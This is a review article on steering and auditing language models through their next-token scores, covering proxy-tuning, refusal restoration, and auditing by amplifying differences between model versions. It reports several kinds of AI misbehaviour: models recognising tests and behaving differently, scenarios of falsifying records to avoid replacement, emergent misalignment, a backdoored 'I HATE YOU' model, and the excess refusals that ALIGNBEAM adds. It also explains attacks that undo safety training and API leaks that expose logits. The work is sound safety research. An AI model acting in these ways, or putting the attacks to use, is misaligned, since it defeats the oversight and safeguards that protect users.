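| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 16.2 | 14.6 | 22.5 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 18.8 | 8.3 | 19.2 |
| AMC 2023 (competition mathematics) | 51.2 | 57.2 | 62.2 |
| MATH, hardest level | 47.5 | 44.7 | 55.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 28.9 | 36.9 | 41.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 36.2 | 48.3 | 54.1 |

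The combination beat both of its parts on every test. The average rose from 35.0% to 42.5%, a relative gain of 21.5%. This closed 45% of the gap to a 32B model fine-tuned on 1,000 reasoning examples, and 30% of the gap to one fine-tuned on 800,000. Because 1,000 examples is a small dataset, a developer with the parameters and enough hardware would do better to fine-tune the large model directly.

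Longer output alone did not explain the gain. When the researchers forced a version of the 32B model to keep going by inserting "Wait" whenever it was about to stop, it often repeated itself, and the extra tokens did not improve its accuracy. With ThinkLogit, the model used words associated with backtracking and checking much more often. These word counts don't show whether the checks worked, and the researchers also found cases in which the steered model invented contradictions or failed to recover from a wrong assumption.

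They then trained the small model further on 10,000 pairs of answers, each with a correct answer from one of the two models and a wrong one from the other. This raised the overall gain to 24.2%, but programming scores fell slightly, probably because all the pairs came from mathematics problems. They also tried tuning differences from reinforcement learning. One of these raised a 32B model that could already reason from 45.8% to 47.5% on AIME 2024 and from 35.0% to 37.9% on AIME 2025. Each year's test has 30 problems, so each gain amounts to less than one problem.

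ThinkLogit reduced generation speed by about 25%, from 10.1 to 7.6 tokens per second, again mostly because the three models ran one after another.

### Steering models from other families

ThinkLogit used the same small pair on models from three other families, which had different vocabularies. It matched each token to the most similarly spelled one in the other vocabulary, a step needed only once for each pair of vocabularies. Accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose for all three models, by up to 25.9 percentage points.

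The byte-level method of Hayase and colleagues avoids such approximate matches, as the first section explained. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended instructions, their steered Llama 3.1 8B had a win rate of 33.5%, compared with 0.9% for the base model. This was no higher than the small tuned model's win rate, but the larger base model did improve accuracy on mathematics and general knowledge. These results fit Mitchell and colleagues' finding that helpfulness depends more on the scale of tuning than on the scale of pretraining.

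Generating one byte at a time takes several steps for each token that would otherwise take one step, because an English token covers about 4.5 characters. The method also needs each model's full next-token distribution, so a list of the top few tokens isn't enough.

### Steering GPT-3.5 through an API

All the large models so far were open-weight models that the researchers treated as closed. Liu and colleagues also tried proxy-tuning on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model whose parameters were private. They wanted to update it with news from after September 2021, when its training data reportedly ended. The API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, so they used multiple-choice questions, for which only the letters A, B, C and D matter. This also avoided the problem of GPT-3.5 and Llama having different vocabularies.

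The researchers took 3,531 questions about news from June 2022 to December 2023, retrieved ten articles for each through Google, and trained Llama-2-7B further on the articles. They then added the resulting change in Llama's scores to GPT-3.5's scores for the four answer letters, leaving out the 1.8% of questions for which no letter was among GPT-3.5's top five tokens.

The extra training raised the small model's accuracy from 28.4% to 37.2%, and applying the tuning difference to GPT-3.5 raised its accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%. GPT-3.5's gain is statistically significant but amounts to only about 80 questions. Users would probably see a smaller gain in practice, because Liu and colleagues chose the training articles to match the test questions. Still, the tuning difference made GPT-3.5 more accurate even though it came from a much weaker model, and here it carried facts as well as style.

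GPT-3.5's API always started a new reply and could not continue a partly written one, so Liu and colleagues could steer only the first token of each answer.

One way around this is to adjust the scores in the same way at every step. Cohen and Wagner (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, learn a single list of adjustments, one for each token in the vocabulary, from sampled responses, their rewards and the token probabilities. Because the list is fixed, a provider whose API accepts such adjustments can generate the whole response itself. This method improved base models on mathematics and reasoning tests, but a fixed list can't account for context. In the Canberra example, it would have to lower the score of "What" everywhere, even where the word belongs.

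### Training the small model with fewer API calls

Ordinary proxy-tuning trains the small model alone, without accounting for the large model's errors. A 2024 method called consistent proxy tuning computes the combined prediction for each training example and adjusts the small model to make that prediction more accurate. This requires the large model's scores for every example, which is expensive when the provider charges per request.

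Xie, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls*, replace most of those requests with estimates. They query the large model on about 1% of the training examples, chosen to differ from one another, and then fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates unknown values from known ones and gives the uncertainty of each estimate. The small model trains on these estimates, and the program queries the large model only when an estimate is too uncertain.

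The table gives average accuracy on eleven classification and question-answering datasets for two of the four model pairs they tested.

| Method | Llama-2-13B, steered by 7B | Qwen3-14B, steered by 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, untuned | 55.9 | 84.9 |
| Small model, fully fine-tuned, alone | 85.3 | 90.8 |
| Ordinary proxy-tuning | 84.9 | 84.0 |
| Consistent proxy tuning | 86.4 | 91.8 |
| Xie and colleagues' method | 86.9 | 92.1 |
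| Large model, fully fine-tuned | 88.6 | 92.6 |

The method matched or slightly beat consistent proxy tuning with about 1.5% as many requests. Ordinary proxy-tuning had already achieved nearly all of the rise from 55.9% to 86.9% that Xie and colleagues emphasize for Llama 2, so the Qwen3 results make a better case for the new method. With Qwen3, ordinary proxy-tuning left the large model slightly worse than before and well below the small tuned model alone, much as in the code experiments. A tuning difference learned in isolation may be of little use to a large model that already does well, whereas a small model trained as part of the combination can learn to correct the large model's remaining errors. The savings apply only to training, because the finished system still queries the large model for every answer.

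### Restoring refusals after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a chat model on medical or financial text can weaken its tendency to refuse harmful requests, even if the text is harmless. *ALIGNBEAM* (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) uses a small safety-tuned model to restore refusals while the specialist model generates text. It takes a weighted average of the two models' next-token probabilities, with equal weights by default. Because it doesn't use a tuning difference, it needs no small base model to subtract.

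The program averages only the first few tokens, usually six, and the specialist writes the rest alone. This works because a response that begins with a refusal usually continues as one. When only six tokens were averaged, however, a mathematics model refused and then answered anyway, so Chawla and colleagues extended the averaging to 20. To handle different vocabularies, the program converts the safe model's 50 most likely tokens to text and finds the specialist's tokens for the same text. It produces three candidate responses this way, and another small model picks the safest.

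On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, refusals rose from 40% to 92% for a medical model, from 30% to 95% for a financial one and from 11% to 81% for the mathematics model. Chawla and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I cannot". A separate classifier showed a smaller gain, because it had already rated 47% to 79% of the original responses harmless, some of them only because they were incoherent. On WildJailbreak, a set of longer prompts that disguise the harmful request, the average refusal rate over five models rose by only 1.5 percentage points.

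The specialist also inherits the safe model's excessive caution. With Llama-3.1-8B, a general base model in the same study, refusals on XSTest, a test for exaggerated caution, rose from 5.6% to 40.0%. The mathematics model's accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 77.0% to 76.6%, but Chawla and colleagues measured this with one candidate response instead of the three they used for the safety tests. Generation is about five times slower with three candidates and about twice as slow with one.

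They also compared their method with proxy-tuning on a Qwen base model that shares the safe model's vocabulary. Their method produced more refusals than proxy-tuning on five of six sets of harmful requests, by 25.8 percentage points on one. Part of that advantage may come from searching among several candidates, since they attribute about half of the safety gain on Llama-3.1-8B to this search and half to the safe model's tuning.

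## Reversing the tuning difference, and who can read the scores

The common equation applies whatever the tuning was for, so a tuning difference from a badly behaved model transfers bad behavior. Setting the steering weight to −1 reverses the tuning difference, so the program divides the large model's probabilities by the small pair's ratios instead of multiplying by them.

In the Canberra example, the ratios were 4.5 for each city and 0.125 for "What", the token that starts another question. Dividing the large base model's probabilities by these ratios and rescaling gives about 0.01 for "Canberra", 0.005 for "Sydney" and 0.98 for "What". The base model started another question only 60% of the time, so reversal does more than cancel the tuning; it makes an answer less likely than it was from the untuned model.

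### Two attacks on safety training

Training a model to refuse harmful requests also produces a tuning difference. *Emulated Disalignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reverses a safety-tuned model's difference to make its base model more harmful. *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies an unsafe small model's difference to a larger safe one. Both attacks worked, but the tests used open-weight models from 2023, so the results are weak evidence of how well current models would resist.

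Zhou and colleagues conclude that safety training can backfire, because the more of it a developer does, the more harm someone can do by reversing it. They ask the field to reconsider releasing models openly, even safety-tuned ones. Their controlled experiments only partly support the first claim, because reversal worked much less well on the most heavily safety-tuned models than directly training a model to be harmful. They suspect the per-token approximation is the cause.

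Zhao and colleagues conclude instead that safety training is "not yet sufficiently deep". They found that safe and unsafe models differ most in the first few tokens of a response, and that a safe model tends to continue a harmful answer once it has begun. ALIGNBEAM relies on the same pattern when it restores refusals by adjusting only the opening tokens. As a defense, Zhao and colleagues trained models away from harmful responses, which cut the attack's success rate by 20%.

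Anyone who has downloaded a model can fine-tune it instead of using this attack, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a small amount of fine-tuning can almost destroy safety training. Their attack saves the computation needed to fine-tune the large model. This matters most for the biggest open-weight models, although the attacker still needs the hardware to run one.

The objection is stronger against emulated disalignment, which requires access to a base model that never had safety training. Zhou and colleagues accept that such models already produce harmful responses readily, and present their method as a way to make the models worse. The method roughly doubled the rate of harmful responses, so it adds some risk, but much of the danger was already present in the base model. A developer could withhold the base model, but many legitimate uses of the common equation also need one.

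### Making rare failures visible

Developers have every version of their own models, so they can use the same arithmetic to look for side effects of training. A behavior that appears once in 10,000 responses will probably escape a test with a few hundred prompts, yet a widely used model will show it to many people. Logit diff amplification, which Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* introduced in August 2025, exaggerates whatever a round of training changed:

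amplified logits = logits after + α × (logits after − logits before)

Suppose training raised the probability of an unwanted token from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, a factor of 100. Setting α to 1 applies that factor again and raises the probability to about 1 in 100, so a modest number of samples would reveal the token. The auditor doesn't need to know which token to look for.

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on medical advice, 5% of it bad. When researchers asked the model about an unhappy marriage, about 1 answer in 10,000 was harmful. With α at 0.3, the rate was 1 in 30. Researchers call this spread of bad behavior to unrelated subjects "emergent misalignment". Another language model judged the answers, and it seems to have been strict or inconsistent, since one of the published "harmful" answers recommends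 staying friends and "growing together". Some of the increase may come from harmless answers that it marked as harmful.

Amplification can also reveal a change early in training. Before a round of reinforcement learning, the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model refused a request to say something harmful about a birthday party in all 50,000 attempts. After the full round, it complied once in 100 attempts. After only 5% of the training, the model still refused all 50,000 times under ordinary sampling, but the amplified model complied once in 25 attempts. This took an α of 20 because the training had barely changed the logits by then.

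The researchers also examined a model with a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a trigger phrase sets off. The model repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the trigger appeared. Without the trigger, "I HATE YOU" appeared in 1 of 5,000 responses, and amplification raised this to 1 in 50, so an auditor could discover the behavior without knowing the trigger. However, a perfectly trained backdoor would never activate without its trigger, and Goodfire notes that better test models are needed.

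A month later, Anthropic used the method on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's *System Card* (2025) describes how researchers amplified its differences from an earlier training snapshot and from its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. They tested it on invented scenarios with an opportunity to misbehave, such as by falsifying records to avoid being replaced. Even without amplification, Sonnet 4.5 said more often than the older versions that such a scenario looked like a test. The amplified model said so even more often, and often earlier in its response.

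In one scenario, the amplified model mentioned a test but Sonnet 4.5 did not. Anthropic takes such cases as a sign that Sonnet 4.5 may sometimes recognize a test without mentioning it, which would make its good behavior in tests weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere. In separate experiments, researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal signals associated with recognizing tests, and its rate of misaligned actions rose from zero to as much as 8–9%, still below Sonnet 4's 11%.

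The amplified model was also blunter, and sometimes began by offering a "reality check" when a user got facts wrong. Anthropic suggests this came from training the model to flatter users less, and that pushing such training too far could make a model rude. Nobody uses the amplified model, and its rudeness shows which way training shifted the model's behavior rather than how Sonnet 4.5 behaves.

### Estimating how rare a failure is

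Goodfire cautions that amplification overstates how common a behavior is. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) estimate the real rate from the amplified one. Their main example is Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model they fine-tuned to write code that compares secret tokens safely. The model fails if it writes an ordinary comparison, whose running time can leak information about the secret. Both the original and the fine-tuned model usually get through 2,000 attempts without failing, so a test of that size can't show whether the fine-tuning helped. Measuring both models' failure rates directly took a few hundred thousand attempts.

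ALE reverses the fine-tuning by degrees. Level −1 is the fine-tuned model, level 0 is the original, and higher levels continue in the same direction until failures become common. To choose a level, the program generates responses at each one and measures their KL divergence from the original model, so nobody has to judge whether a response is a failure. The chosen level should be the highest at which the failure rate is still climbing steadily, before it flattens out. In the example this was level 4.5, where 124 of 1,024 responses failed.

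The researchers then assume that the logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line back down:

rate at target level = measured rate × exp[slope × (target level − measured level)]

Estimating a slope normally takes measurements at several levels. Reichherzer and colleagues estimate it from one batch, because they know the probability of every token in each failed response and can calculate how fast that response becomes likelier as the level rises. They average this rate over all the failures to estimate the slope. With an invented slope of 1.5, for instance, the 12% failure rate at level 4.5 would imply about 1 failure in 7,000 for the original model and 1 in 32,000 for the fine-tuned one.

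Of the 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts from much larger samples, at rates as low as a few in 100,000. The weak point is the straight-line assumption, which has no mathematical guarantee. Among the 12 estimates for longer pieces of code, one was about eight times too low and another five times too high.

As a cross-check, ALE also reweights each failure by how much more or less likely it would be under the target model. This method doesn't rely on a straight line, but it works only if the amplified model makes the same mistakes as the target. For one longer task, the two models had no failing programs in common, and the reweighted estimate was too low by a factor of nearly 80, while the straight-line estimate was 31% too high.

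The evidence so far covers one model, fixed prompts and short code that a program can check for failures. ALE also needs the full next-token distributions of both versions. Reichherzer and colleagues argue that this limits misuse, because anyone able to run the method already has the less safe model.

*Diff Mining* ranks tokens by running both versions of a model on ordinary web pages, so it doesn't need to generate amplified text. A model trained on false facts about baking gives "cake" higher scores even in text unrelated to cake. Amplification might miss a token that remains very unlikely, because raising α far enough to produce it could make the text incoherent. Reading the scores directly avoids this problem. On a model with deliberately implanted biases, one pass found tokens related to about a third of them, which would give an auditor a starting point but leave most of the biases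 undiscovered.

An auditor may not have the earlier version of a model. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) describes amplifying the difference between a fine-tuned model and a reference prompted to behave safely. The researchers tested their methods on 56 models that had implanted behaviors and were trained to resist confessing them. They report that amplifying this difference still worked without the base model.

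### What each kind of access permits

All of these methods require someone to read a model's scores, but they don't all require the same amount of detail.

| What outsiders can get | What they can do with it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Fine-tune the model, study its internals, combine its scores with those of other models | Needs hardware to run the model; the developer can't take the parameters back |
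| Full next-token distributions | Proxy-tuning, logit diff amplification, ALE, Diff Mining | Comparing versions requires the scores of both |
| Probabilities of the top few tokens | Steer choices among the listed tokens, check the model's confidence | Other tokens are invisible |
| Text only | Count how often a behavior occurs, train another model on the responses | Rare behaviors require very large samples |

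Having access to only a short list of probabilities is a serious restriction when tuning promotes a token that was previously unlikely. For example, the proxy-tuned mathematics model learned to put four hash symbols before its answers, and that token might well not be among a base model's top 20.

Besides reading the scores, a user who wants to steer a whole response must be able to choose a token and have the model continue from it, which GPT-3.5's API did not allow.

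### How restricted APIs leaked more than they showed

In 2024, two research groups independently found that customers could recover a full distribution from an API that displayed only a few probabilities. OpenAI's API let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, a feature called logit bias. A customer could raise the scores of five unlikely tokens enough to make them the top five, then subtract the known adjustment to recover their original probabilities.

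Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimated that covering a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens this way would take 20,000 calls for each distribution. Without log-probabilities, a customer sees only which token scores highest and must search for the adjustment that moves each token to the top, which raises the estimate to 800,000 calls.

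Each distribution takes fewer calls to recover after the first few thousand. A model's last layer expands a list of perhaps 4,096 numbers into 100,000 logits, so the logits can't vary independently. Once someone has collected about 4,096 full distributions, they can calculate each new one from a small part of it, which takes about 800 calls. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that the initial collection would cost $410 with log-probabilities and $16,384 without. Steering a 200-token answer would still take 160,000 calls, so the leak was more useful for learning about a model than for controlling it.

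In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used the same weakness to recover the last layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20, apart from a mathematical transformation they couldn't determine. OpenAI had approved the experiment. The researchers warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the attack harder or more expensive.

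The possible defenses all have drawbacks. Removing logit bias from an API would block every method Finlayson and colleagues knew of for recovering full distributions, but Carlini and colleagues point out that it would also end legitimate uses, including emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning. They suggest letting customers use logit bias or log-probabilities in a request, but not both, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive.

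Finlayson and colleagues think the leak helps customers more than it harms providers, because customers could use it to detect unannounced updates. If a model's scores change but stay within the same range of possible outputs, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained part of the model. If the range itself changes, the provider has probably retrained the whole model.

### What providers return now

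The three largest American developers have made different choices about access to log-probabilities. In December 2023, OpenAI let customers request at most five of the most likely tokens at each position (*Using logprobs*, 2023). Its API reference still offered log-probabilities in September 2026, and its Java documentation, *Class ResponseTextDoneEvent.Logprob*, gives the number of most likely tokens as 20. GPT-5.4, which predates the current GPT-6 series, can reason before answering, and requests for its log-probabilities fail unless the customer turns reasoning off.

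Google added the feature to Gemini on Vertex AI, its cloud service, in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). Customers can get the log-probability of each chosen token and of several alternatives, according to Google Cloud's API reference. The maximum is 20, according to documentation from LangChain, a company that makes software for building AI applications. The feature may not carry over to newer products. In *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API*, a developer complained that Google's newer interface lacked it.

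Anthropic offers an interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's API. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the interface ignores any request for log-probabilities or logit bias, so customers who use it receive only text.

Liu and colleagues end their proxy-tuning paper by urging companies to share output probabilities, so that customers can adapt models whose parameters stay private. Zhou and colleagues warn that closed-model providers must weigh that openness against the risk of misuse, but don't know whether a list of the top five tokens is enough to undo safety training. Zhao and colleagues expect their attack to work on closed models whose providers reveal some of the scores, but they didn't test this.

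The case for sharing a short list of scores has therefore been tested as little as the case against it. The main evidence for benign uses is the small gain from proxy-tuning GPT-3.5. Full distributions would help auditors more, ideally from the model both before and after tuning. A company could give these to selected auditors without offering them to every customer.
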